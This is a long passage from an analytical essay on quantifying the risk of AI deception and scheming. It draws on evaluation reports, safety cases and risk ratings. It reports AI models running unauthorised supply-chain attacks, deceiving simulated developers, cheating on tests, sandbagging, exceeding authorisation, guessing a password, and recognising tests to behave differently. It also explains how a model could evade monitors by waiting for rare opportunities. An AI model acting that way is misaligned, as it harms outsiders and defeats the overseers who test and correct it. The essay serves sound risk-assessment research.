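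AISI then tested for similar behaviour in a simulation. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra deceived simulated software developers in some runs, but the percentages include all completed attacks, whether or not they involved a lie. Astra also often asked for permission first, which the older models never did and which a system trying to conceal an attack would be unlikely to do. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval.

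OpenAI's own tests ranked the same two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company's finding that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also found Astra much less likely than Sol to take misaligned actions in realistic browsing and office work. Both sets of results may be correct, because they come from different situations. This is the reference class problem again. Anyone predicting how Astra will behave in a hospital's accounts department has to decide which tests most resemble that setting.

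Breaking the rules of a test is more common than deception. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that an automated monitor found every model trying to cheat at least some of the time in AISI's cyber security exercises. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a figure of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. AISI's use of "cheating" does not imply an intention to deceive. When AISI asked the models about their conduct afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time, and AISI thinks some may have misunderstood the rules.

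#### Rerunning a single decision

In October 2026 Anthropic used the record of the Mythos 5 incident to restart the model many times from a particular point before the attack. Analysts of terrorism cannot replay an attacker's decisions in this way. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of the replays. Three other models, starting from the same kind of point, did so in 0 to 13 per cent.

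The 83 per cent is the probability of one branch in an event tree. The branch represents a choice, but Anthropic obtained its probability by counting. The figure applies only to runs in which the model reaches that point. If a model gets there in one run out of 500, it will begin such an attack in about one run in 600. Nobody has measured how often ordinary use leads to a similar point, so the 83 per cent cannot yet be converted into a rate for ordinary use.

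The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that AISI, in its own replays, edited the model's summary of events to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attack did not fall. When asked whether going ahead would do harm, Mythos 5 often agreed that it would, and then went ahead. A human attacker who learned something this important about a target might well change plans. Mythos 5 was less responsive to such information, which is worrying but makes its conduct easier to predict. However, AISI varied the facts about the target, and a model might respond more to a change in its chance of getting caught.

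### What a clean test shows

Suppose a model goes through 3,000 test runs without deceiving anyone. If its true rate of deception is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean result is

(1 − p)^3000

If an AI system deceives with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no deception in 3,000 runs is (1 − p)^3000. This equals 5 per cent when p is about 0.001, so a tester who sees no deception can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit at this confidence level is 3 divided by the number of clean runs.

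A rate of 0.1 per cent still means 10,000 deceptions in 10 million uses. The tester would need about 30 million clean runs to show with the same confidence that 10 million uses would produce no more than one deception on average. That many runs may be practical for short questions with automatic grading, but it is impractical for tasks that take an agent many hours and need a person to read the transcript.

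Time for testing is also short. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review for signs of misalignment before letting its staff use an earlier model, Mythos Preview, more widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviour emerged only after the review, during monitored internal use.

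### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

Even when a model never misbehaves during a test, the tester may be able to estimate how likely it is to do so. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the behaviour in question. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost certainly look harmless if someone tries it once, but a tester can estimate the probability by sampling repeatedly, or in some cases calculate it directly from the model's output.

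Small probabilities add up when a model has many users. If 10,000 people each send a prompt with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a bad answer, the chance that at least one of them gets one is 63 per cent. A large group of users will also include a few whose prompts are much riskier than any in testing, and those prompts account for much of the risk.

Jones and colleagues found that the risk of the worst prompts rises in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, then

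−log Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

where c and k are constants that the tester estimates from the ten riskiest prompts in the test. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, or 10^−4, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10^−3. The exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, to three quarters of its size. By the formula, it shrinks by the same proportion with every further tenfold increase.

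| Number of prompts | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | about 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | about 1 in 50 |

Jones and colleagues mainly tested requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the truth in 86 per cent of cases. Across a wider range of settings, they came that close in 72 per cent of cases. They underestimated the risk about a third of the time. A simpler curve, which they fitted to all the prompts instead of only the riskiest, underestimated it 72 per cent of the time.

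They also tried the method on misaligned choices. They generated 100,000 sets of instructions like those a business uses to set a model up as a sales or medical assistant. Under each set, the model answered questions with two options, one of which would gain it power, keep it from being switched off or move its own data elsewhere. In the most important tests, the researchers forecast how often instructions in the large sample would make the model prefer the bad option when none in the small sample had. Their forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler curve.

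An error of a factor of 11 is tolerable if the forecast is one in a billion, but it would matter a great deal to an official weighing a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe. The questions also did not test deception, and Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions might not reflect what it does when it can act freely. Most importantly, they assumed that test prompts and later prompts come from the same source, and did not study what happens when the sources differ.

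### Evaluation awareness

A system that recognises a test can behave differently in it than in real use, however carefully the tester chose the prompts. Souly and colleagues measured how often models mentioned, without being asked, that they might be in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5 per cent of cases when it answered directly and 36.3 per cent when it reasoned first. The figures for a preview of the later Claude Opus 4.5 were 12.7 and 17.1 per cent. The figure for GPT-5 was zero, but the testers could not see its reasoning.

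Souly and colleagues asked the models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real work. Opus 4.5 was slightly better at this than Sonnet 4.5, so its lower figures do not show that it was worse at recognising tests. When both transcripts showed ordinary programming, no model did much better than chance, and the best was right 62 per cent of the time. But all of them could pick out the sabotage tests. Although the simulated tools and users were convincing, the models could recognise these tests by their subject, because few people ask a model to help alter its own values.

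When the task itself makes a model suspect a test, the suspicion undermines the test less than it seems to. If someone later gives the model such a task for real, it will presumably suspect a test again and behave as it did in the simulation. The test misleads only if something else in the real situation, such as access to real company files, convinces the model that nobody is checking.

Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models took fewer covert actions when they recognised a test. The researchers obtained causal evidence for this by changing what the models' written reasoning said about being tested. They therefore could not rule out that part of the fall from 13 to 0.4 per cent came from models getting better at spotting tests.

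A tester could treat every measured rate as a minimum if awareness always made models behave better, but a model that believes its victims are imaginary may behave worse. AISI names this as the main limitation of its September simulations, since Astra may have attacked more or less freely after noticing signs that the network was artificial. The replays of Mythos 5 are evidence against the idea that it attacked only because it thought the target was simulated, as the correction did not change the rate. They don't settle the question, because the model tended to conclude again that the target was simulated.

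### Shared failures, rare opportunities and new models

The calculation for 3,000 clean runs assumes that the runs are independent. Two models could each deceive users in 0.1 per cent of cases. The first does so at random, so 10 million uses produce about 10,000 deceptions, give or take 200. The second deceives nobody on most days, but on one day in a thousand something in the news causes every copy to deceive users. If a tester carries out all 3,000 runs on the same afternoon, they provide 3,000 independent observations of the first model but only one of the second. The test will almost certainly expose the first model, but it will miss the second 999 times in 1,000.

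Real incidents have clustered in this way. If the 122 runs in AISI's exercise had been independent, 10 bad runs would imply a true rate between about 4 and 15 per cent. But AISI reports that most of the 19 actions belonged to one line of activity by one agent, and that agents in later runs found and used what an earlier one had left behind. Anthropic found similar clustering when it searched its records for tests in which its models had reached the open internet. It used Claude to review 9.2 million suspicious transcripts and found the four serious incidents it already knew about and no others as bad. All four came from exercises built by the same outside partner, which had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. These incidents were more break-ins under a false impression than deceptions, and they are statistically closer to one event than to four.

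A deceptive model can also wait for a good opportunity. Suppose it would mislead its developer only when it had a great deal to gain and almost no chance of getting caught, and that such an opportunity comes up once in 100,000 uses. The chance that 3,000 ordinary test runs include at least one is about 3 per cent, whereas 10 million uses would include about 100. The extrapolation method used by Jones and colleagues would not help, because it relies on the riskiest test prompts being milder versions of the dangerous ones. A model that waits behaves perfectly on those test prompts, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

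Testers can artificially create an opportunity for a model to misbehave, as Souly and colleagues did, but it has to be convincing. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they might miss a model that sabotages research only when it is very confident of not getting caught. To detect such a model, testers would have to persuade it that it would not get caught.

Finally, a measured rate applies only to the model tested, and developers replace their models every few months. In AISI's simulations, three successive OpenAI models, starting with GPT-5.5, attacked in 0, 6.3 and 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.5's rate would have been a poor guide to its successors' behaviour. Testers also cannot assume that the rate will keep rising with the next model. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often, and concluded that the details of training matter a good deal.

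By December 2026 AISI had tested a successor to Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, as GPT-6 Astra had, but typically took about 15 hours instead of 43. These runs show what the new model can do when told to attack, but they can't be used to estimate how often it would attack without being told. The 29.2 per cent figure was measured on a different model.

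The conditions that keep the totals for software attacks steady are mostly missing for deception by AI systems, because copies of one model do not act independently and its successor may be released before anyone has collected enough evidence about it. Measured rates are most reliable for frequent misconduct by a model already in use, such as cheating on difficult tasks, because its developer can keep counting incidents and notice a change within days.

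### Degrees of belief about scheming

The probability that a future AI system will scheme can't be calculated by counting past cases, so any estimate has to rest on argument. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for one at length in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He considers advanced systems that pursue goals and understand their own situation, and estimates a probability of about 25 per cent that ordinary training methods would produce one that behaves well during training in order to gain power later.

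His argument for taking the possibility seriously starts from the fact that training rewards behaviour regardless of motive. A system that wants to be helpful will do well, but so will one that has a different goal and has worked out that doing well now will protect that goal until it has more freedom. A great many goals could lead to good behaviour for this second reason. If training produces one of them more or less by accident, the system may be a schemer, and the developer would see nothing wrong.

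Carlsmith's estimate is well below 50 per cent because each condition for deception might not hold. The system must have a goal that concerns what happens long after training ends. Its good behaviour must protect that goal, but further training might change the goal anyway. The system must also put effort into working out how to appear well behaved, and training may favour systems that skip this and simply do the task.

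In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope disputed the first part of the case. They argued that the number of possible goals of each kind shows nothing about which kind training will produce. They pointed out that, by the same reasoning, neural networks should hardly ever work on new data, because far more networks memorise their training examples than learn the general pattern, yet in practice they usually learn the pattern. This is a strong objection to treating all goals as equally likely. Carlsmith did not claim that they are, so the objection is weaker against his estimate, but it still removes much of the reason for starting from a high number.

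Ryan Greenblatt, who researches defences against scheming, gave a similar figure in January 2025. In *How will we update about scheming?* he put the probability at about 25 per cent for the first systems able to replace top human experts. He and Carlsmith rely on many of the same arguments, so their agreement is only weak confirmation. It is more useful to ask what evidence would change the estimate, which is the question in his title.

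#### Updating on a passed test

Suppose a developer starts with a 10 per cent degree of belief that a new model is a deceiver. The model then takes a test that honest models pass 98 per cent of the time. If deceivers would pass 90 per cent of the time, the probability after a pass is

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.98) = 0.093

or 9.3 per cent, so the test has told the developer almost nothing. If deceivers would pass only 20 per cent of the time, the same result lowers the probability to 2.2 per cent.

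| Share of deceivers that pass | Probability after a pass, starting from 10% | Starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.3% | 23.4% |
| 50% | 5.4% | 14.5% |
| 20% | 2.2% | 6.4% |

A developer who starts with a 25 per cent probability of deception and has a good test will, once the model passes, have a lower estimate than one who starts at 10 per cent and has a poor test. The dispute between Carlsmith and his critics therefore matters less than how often deceptive models pass the test. Nobody knows how often they do, because nobody has a set of confirmed deceptive models to test. Researchers can train models to deceive and count how many the test catches, but these models may be easier to catch than ones that became deceptive without being taught.

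Repeating a poor test may not help either. If each result were independent, ten passes in a row would cut the 10 per cent probability of deception to 4.5 per cent, even with deceivers passing each test 90 per cent of the time. But if deceivers pass that often because nine out of ten can recognise this kind of test, those nine will pass all ten times, while about 18 per cent of honest models will fail at least once. The probability of deception after ten passes is then 10.9 per cent, slightly higher than at the start, so a perfect record is slight evidence of deception.

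### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Carlsmith had earlier tried to calculate the danger as a nuclear engineer would, by splitting a catastrophe before 2070 into six steps, each conditional on the ones before it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the first step is whether anyone can build the relevant systems, the fifth is whether those systems permanently take control from humanity, and the last is whether that would be an existential catastrophe. He gave the steps probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 per cent, which multiply to about 5 per cent. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises the result to 12 per cent, and few people could defend any of those five to within ten points. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

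His chain treats the systems' intentions as a single step, whether some of them would seek power in ways their makers did not intend, and he estimated its probability by judgement. Newer proposals have more structure. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), has assessors list what a system can do, what it knows and what it has access to, trace paths from there to harm, and assign each path to a band of likelihood and severity. They must also record the evidence and assumptions behind each judgement. This avoids the false precision of the 2006 bioterrorism tree, and an outsider could see which judgements matter most, as the National Research Council had wanted. But when a path depends on the system choosing to deceive, the assessor must still estimate how likely that choice is.

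Other researchers consider only human intentions. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, models nine kinds of cyber attack. For each, experts and simulated experts use the AI's scores on standard hacking tests to help estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. The method is a more detailed version of the threat-vulnerability-consequence formula. It has a firmer basis than the bioterrorism assessment did, because cyber attacks are common enough to provide a baseline. The paper does not model attacks by the AI system itself.

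Uuk and colleagues graded the evidence instead of estimating a probability. But a developer deciding whether to release a model has to act on some estimate, even if nobody writes it down.

An assessment of deception could replace some of the guesses with counts. Replays like Anthropic's can estimate how likely a given model is to deceive or attack once it has reached a certain point, and monitoring can show how often models in real use reach such points. Both numbers would need measuring again for each new model and whenever its safeguards changed, which is feasible with software but never was with DHS's panels of experts. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly recommends releasing models in stages, watching them in use and renewing their authorisation regularly. Suppose a developer first allows 100,000 monitored uses and finds no deception. The upper limit on the rate of deception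 is then about 0.003 per cent. That limit applies to later uses only if the model behaves the same way in them, and a model that was waiting until the wider release to deceive would also show no deception in the first 100,000 uses.

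## Assuming an AI system may deceive and testing what it could do

A developer who can't tell whether a model is waiting for a better opportunity to deceive can assume that it is, and test whether it could do serious harm if it tried. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. The approach resembles the design basis threat used in nuclear security, except that testers can measure the adversary's skills directly instead of inferring them from intelligence reports.

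Developers present such arguments in safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did.

### The steps of an inability argument

Suppose a bank uses a model to write payment software and worries that the model might secretly insert a flaw that lets someone drain accounts. The argument would go as follows:

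1. Assume that the model wants to insert the flaw and will take any good chance to do so.
2. List what it would have to be able to do. It would need to write a flaw that works, disguise it well enough to get past a reviewer, and work out which changes the reviewers check least.
3. Test each ability by telling the model to do its best, with the tools it would have in the real job.
4. Set the pass mark below the level that would be dangerous, to allow for tests that underestimate the model and for improvements before the next round of testing.
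5. If the model falls short on any ability that the plan can't do without, conclude that the plan would fail.

A model can't carry out a harmful plan if it lacks even one ability the plan requires, so testers don't have to show that the model is bad at everything. But they have to be right that the plan requires that ability, and they have to repeat this for every other harmful plan they can think of.

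*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) distinguishes two versions of the argument. In a "scheming inability" argument, the developer claims that the model lacks the reasoning or awareness of its own situation needed to deceive. In a "harm inability" argument, the developer accepts that the model may scheme but claims that it is too weak to cause an unacceptable outcome, even if nobody tries to stop it. The paper already described the leading models of late 2024 as on the verge of the reasoning needed for scheming, though only in a form that people could oversee with modest effort.

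### How intent and ability combine

Let I mean that a model intends harm, and S that it succeeds at some point during a year of use. Then

P(harm) = P(I) × P(S|I)

If P(S|I) is at most 0.001, the probability of harm is at most 0.001, even for someone who is certain that the model intends harm. If P(S|I) is 0.5, the probability of harm is half the probability one assigns to intent.

| Chance of success if the model intends harm | Harm, if intent is 1% likely | Harm, if intent is 25% likely | Harm, if intent is certain |
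|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 80 | 1 in 20 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 2 |

Someone who shares Carlsmith's 25 per cent estimate of the probability of scheming and a sceptic who puts it at 1 per cent could both accept a model in the top row, if both would tolerate a risk of 1 in 1,000. They would probably disagree about a model in the bottom row, and no test of its abilities would resolve that disagreement.

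The chance of success has to cover the whole year. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding on each attempt has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once if it can make 1,000 attempts that year without anyone reacting to the failures.

The limit of 0.001 also holds only if the argument for it is sound. Suppose the developer is 98 per cent sure that the tests are sound. If they are not, the model's chance of success might be 0.5. The overall chance is then 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.5, or about 0.011, which is 11 times the limit. About nine tenths of that comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. An inability argument therefore relies on a degree of belief about the tests instead of one about the model's intentions. This is usually an improvement, because other people can inspect and repeat the tests.

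### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a full argument of this kind in 2025. They used five tests of stealth, a model's ability to get around oversight unnoticed, and eleven tests of situational awareness, its ability to find and use facts about its own deployment. For instance, testers checked whether models used such facts to lift a restriction on themselves.

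Phuong and colleagues argued that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. A model that did well on the tests of one ability could therefore be safe if it did badly on the tests of the other. They concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, and expected the argument to hold for the near future.

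Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining DeepMind's safety case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) praise DeepMind for publishing the case and stating its structure unusually clearly, but find gaps in both premises.

The first premise depends on a comparison with employees. DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. Barrett and colleagues answer with two costly accidents that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more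 than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

The CrowdStrike example is the better one, because the Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. DeepMind could reply that such accidents are extremely rare among the millions of software changes that companies make, but that is poor evidence about sabotage, because a saboteur would look for the change that does the most damage. The examples show that someone under ordinary oversight can cause severe harm, but not how often a saboteur would succeed.

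For the second premise, Barrett and colleagues asked how much more likely the test results would be if the model lacked each ability than if it had it. They judged the results moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro was bad at DeepMind's tasks, but only weak evidence that it would lack the same abilities in real use. DeepMind had not described the system it was assessing in enough detail for them to say more. A model with long-term memory and access to other software can do things that the bare model can't. "Internal deployment" could also mean deployment to one research group or to all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Search and Gmail.

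The reviewers also identified a danger that tests of a single model would miss. A model too weak to do severe harm might still damage the company's safeguards, either deliberately or because staff relied on it too much, and a more capable successor could then exploit the damage. The company would be less safe even though the inability argument for the first model was correct.

The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, and they took their standards from industries such as aviation. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make any decisions or had meant it as research. If it was research, some of their complaints about missing documents are rather harsh. The objection to the first premise applies either way.

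A later paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), adapts the same argument to a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 at a fictional robotics company. It gives three grounds for safety: the agent is unable to scheme, code reviews would catch dangerous code, and physical controls on the robot would prevent injury if the reviews failed. The paper includes a figure of less than 1 in 40,000, which it says needs more justification, and says it expects future versions to drop the claim that the agent is unable to scheme.

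If one of three barriers were dropped, the other two would have to be much more reliable. When three independent barriers must all fail before anyone gets hurt, each can fail about once in 34 times and the chance that all three fail is still only 1 in 40,000. With two barriers, each can fail only once in 200 times for the same overall chance. If the model can also choose when to act, the failures are unlikely to be independent.

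### Capability levels for stealth

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets a threshold for these abilities, called the "Stealth and Situational Awareness" level. A model reaches it when it can learn and use enough about its deployment, and get around basic oversight well enough, that without further safeguards the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

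If a model reaches none of the framework's levels, the company treats its risk as acceptable because the model should lack the ability to contribute substantially to serious harm. This rule relies on an inability argument and does not require anyone to estimate the model's goals.

Intent matters again above the stealth level, where Google DeepMind periodically assesses the remaining risk and may consider the model's tendencies, its abilities and the defences around it. The company can accept the risk if safeguards have reduced it enough, or if it judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous, which is a judgement about P(I).

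The stealth level is a "tracked" level, for harm that would be significant but not severe. The framework also has two higher "critical" levels for models that do AI research. A model reaches the lower critical level when its use has accelerated AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, and the higher one when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. Google requires a safety case only at the critical levels, so a model that was very good at deception but only moderately good at research would need a risk assessment but not a safety case. Version 3.0, from September 2025, had treated misalignment as a separate kind of risk. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, calls the new version better overall but objects that it still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside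 accountability.

The framework allows for progress between tests by setting "alert thresholds" below the critical levels. Suppose a score of 50 on some test would be dangerous, and new versions of a model have gained up to 10 points between assessments. An alert at 35 leaves room for a 10-point gain with 5 points to spare. A model that gained 20 points at once could still pass 50 without first triggering the alert, and past gains don't rule out such a jump. Barrett and colleagues add that developers are trying to increase some of the abilities being tested, since a model that understands its own situation is a more useful assistant.

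### Models that fail on purpose

A model can deliberately do badly on a test to look harmless, which researchers call sandbagging. The inability argument is especially vulnerable to sandbagging because its starting assumption is that the model has bad intentions.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model has some dangerous ability. A test reveals the ability 95 per cent of the time if a model that has it tries its best, but only 10 per cent of the time if the model holds back. The developer runs the test, and it does not reveal the ability.

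| What a model with the ability would do | Chance that the model has the ability after failing |
|---|---|
| Try its best | 1.2% |
| Hold back | 18.4% |

A developer who reports 1.2 per cent is assuming that the model is honest. If the developer assumes bad intent instead, they have to use the second row, where the test provides almost no information.

However, a model needs some of the abilities in question to sandbag effectively. It has to recognise the test, know which result would reassure the testers, and fail in a believable way. A model with really poor situational awareness would probably reveal that it was sandbagging, so the earliest inability arguments are more credible than the later ones. This also gives developers a reason to compare each model with its predecessors, and they should investigate if a new model is better at everything except the tests of dangerous capabilities.

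Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) describes a check for sandbagging in the model, which was released that July. Anthropic sampled 850 transcripts from tests of biological, hacking and AI research abilities, and an automated grader scored them for signs of deliberate failure or other oddities. It gave 18 a score above the minimum. In 16 of these, the model found a way to exploit the scoring for extra points but declined to use it. The other two were odd answers on biology tasks. Anthropic saw no general sign of sandbagging that would have changed the results.

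The company describes this audit as lightweight, and it covered only what the model wrote. In another experiment, an early version of Opus 5 was checking expense claims and wrote that it would point out an overlap between two charges on the same receipt. Its final report counted both charges and did not mention the overlap. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short phrases, and at that point in the task the tool produced "the grader likely won't care". Nobody had told the model that there was a grader. The translations may be inaccurate, and failing to report an overlap is much less serious than hiding a dangerous ability. But if a model can leave this kind of consideration out of its written reasoning, a search of transcripts could miss sandbagging too.

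A more demanding check is to train the model on good solutions to the test and then run the test again. A model that was deliberately underperforming will often improve sharply after very little training. This check requires a supply of good solutions, which may not exist for the most dangerous tasks.

### Models that pass the tests

An inability argument also fails when the model can do the task, as has already happened with some of Anthropic's tests of AI research. The company used to give its models a set of research tasks so hard that a model that failed them could not have sped up AI development much. Opus 5 exceeded the threshold for top human performance on all but two. On one task, making a piece of low-level code run faster, Anthropic considered a 300-fold speedup equivalent to 40 hours of human effort, and Opus 5 achieved a 449-fold speedup. Anthropic accepts that the set "no longer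 provides evidence" that the model falls short of the company's risk thresholds. It now relies mainly on its staff's experience of working with the model and on measures of how fast its research is advancing.

In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the company is "going on vibes" now that the tests are used up. This is a little unfair, since the measures of research speed are more than impressions, though the company publishes only some of them. But when staff report that a model is no substitute for a senior researcher, they are giving an expert judgement, the kind of evidence the tests were meant to replace.

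Tests of stealth still provide some evidence of inability. In SHADE-Arena, testers tell a model to complete both an ordinary task and a harmful one without arousing the suspicion of a second AI system that monitors it. The instructions supply the intent, so the test measures how often the model succeeds given that intent. When the monitor could read the model's reasoning, Opus 5 succeeded in about 4 to 5 per cent of attempts, somewhat more than earlier Opus models. In LinuxArena, a similar test in more realistic software environments, it succeeded in fewer than 1 per cent. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from earlier in 2026, succeeded much more often in both.

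These rates are low but well above 1 in 1,000. At 4 or 5 per cent per attempt, the overall chance of success depends largely on how the company responds to a failure. If it withdraws the model after the first detected attempt, the chance stays near 5 per cent. If it treats each failure as a glitch and carries on, 20 attempts give about a 60 per cent chance of at least one success. Success on one of these tasks is also far from a catastrophe, so neither figure can be used directly as P(S|I) in the formula.

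Situational awareness has grown too. The UK AI Security Institute asked several models to distinguish records of real use from artificial copies. Opus 5 was right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for Opus 4.7, according to the institute's results as reported by Anthropic. One branch of DeepMind's safety argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on the model lacking basic situational awareness, and a safety case for Opus 5 could hardly rely on that.

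The claim that models lack the technical skill to do damage has weakened the most. In AISI's exercise of July 2026, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, so one can no longer argue that such a model is unable to harm outsiders. But AISI found those actions in its records, so they are not evidence that the model can do harm unnoticed. One can still make the narrower argument that current models would have trouble hiding a large, sustained attack from people looking for one. When that argument also becomes doubtful, developers rely more on safeguards outside the model, such as monitoring and limited access.

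### What "very low" and "low" rest on

Anthropic combines evidence about intent with evidence about ability, and expresses the result in words. In its first attempt, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low, though not entirely negligible, risk that misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They based this on the models' abilities, their observed behaviour and the safeguards around them. The company has since rated each major model.

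| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, not negligible |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Very low |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Low |

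The ratings are not strictly comparable, because some refer to catastrophic harm and others to "significantly harmful outcomes".

The rating for Opus 5 rests mostly on a comparison with Fable 5. Anthropic argued that Opus 5 was no more capable overall, showed no more worrying tendencies, and was not good enough at covert action to undermine that assessment. The rating for Fable 5 was an update of an earlier one for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's internal monitoring of Opus 5 found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it checked, all apparently to finish a user's task. An early version of the model tried to guess the password to a service after being accidentally logged out.

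By September the rating had risen to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the company disclosed incidents in which its models had misbehaved during hacking tests. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) keeps the new rating, although Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best score yet on the company's main test of alignment. Opus 5.5 therefore has a worse rating than Opus 5 despite better results. This is reasonable if the rating is a degree of belief, because the incidents gave the company less reason to trust its own tests, which makes a good score on them weaker evidence.

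Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 shows the structure of this argument in the eight claims it defends. The first, about ability, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The third, about intent, is that undetected severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". The sixth is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model does have such misalignment.

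The report expresses likelihoods in words, but the formula needs numbers, and the result depends on which numbers the reader chooses. A reader who takes "very unlikely" as 1 per cent and "somewhat likely" as 70 per cent gets a risk of 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.3 per cent. One who takes them as 5 and 55 per cent gets 0.05 × 0.45, or about 2.3 per cent, more than seven times as much. Both figures overestimate the total risk because they ignore the chance that the misaligned model never tries or lacks the skill. But a safeguard that is only somewhat likely to work puts P(S|I) nearer the bottom of the earlier table than the top, unless the model's lack of skill lowers it. The risk estimate therefore depends heavily on the belief that the models do not intend harm, which an inability argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

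In 1951, Sherman Kent found that his co-authors meant very different odds by "a serious possibility". Risk ratings given only in words can be similarly unclear. The summary of the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 originally gave the risk as "low", while the body said "very low". Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary on 25 June 2026. If both places had given a number, readers could have seen how large the discrepancy was.

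#### Outside reviews of the reports

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. It saw drafts of the pilot report with and without the redactions (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). It also reviewed two successive versions of the Opus 4.6 report. It found that the second generally represented the evidence clearly, but that some parts needed more analysis (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026).

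METR was more critical of a related section, on the risk that AI will speed up AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic used. The review also says the argument did not account for the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it.

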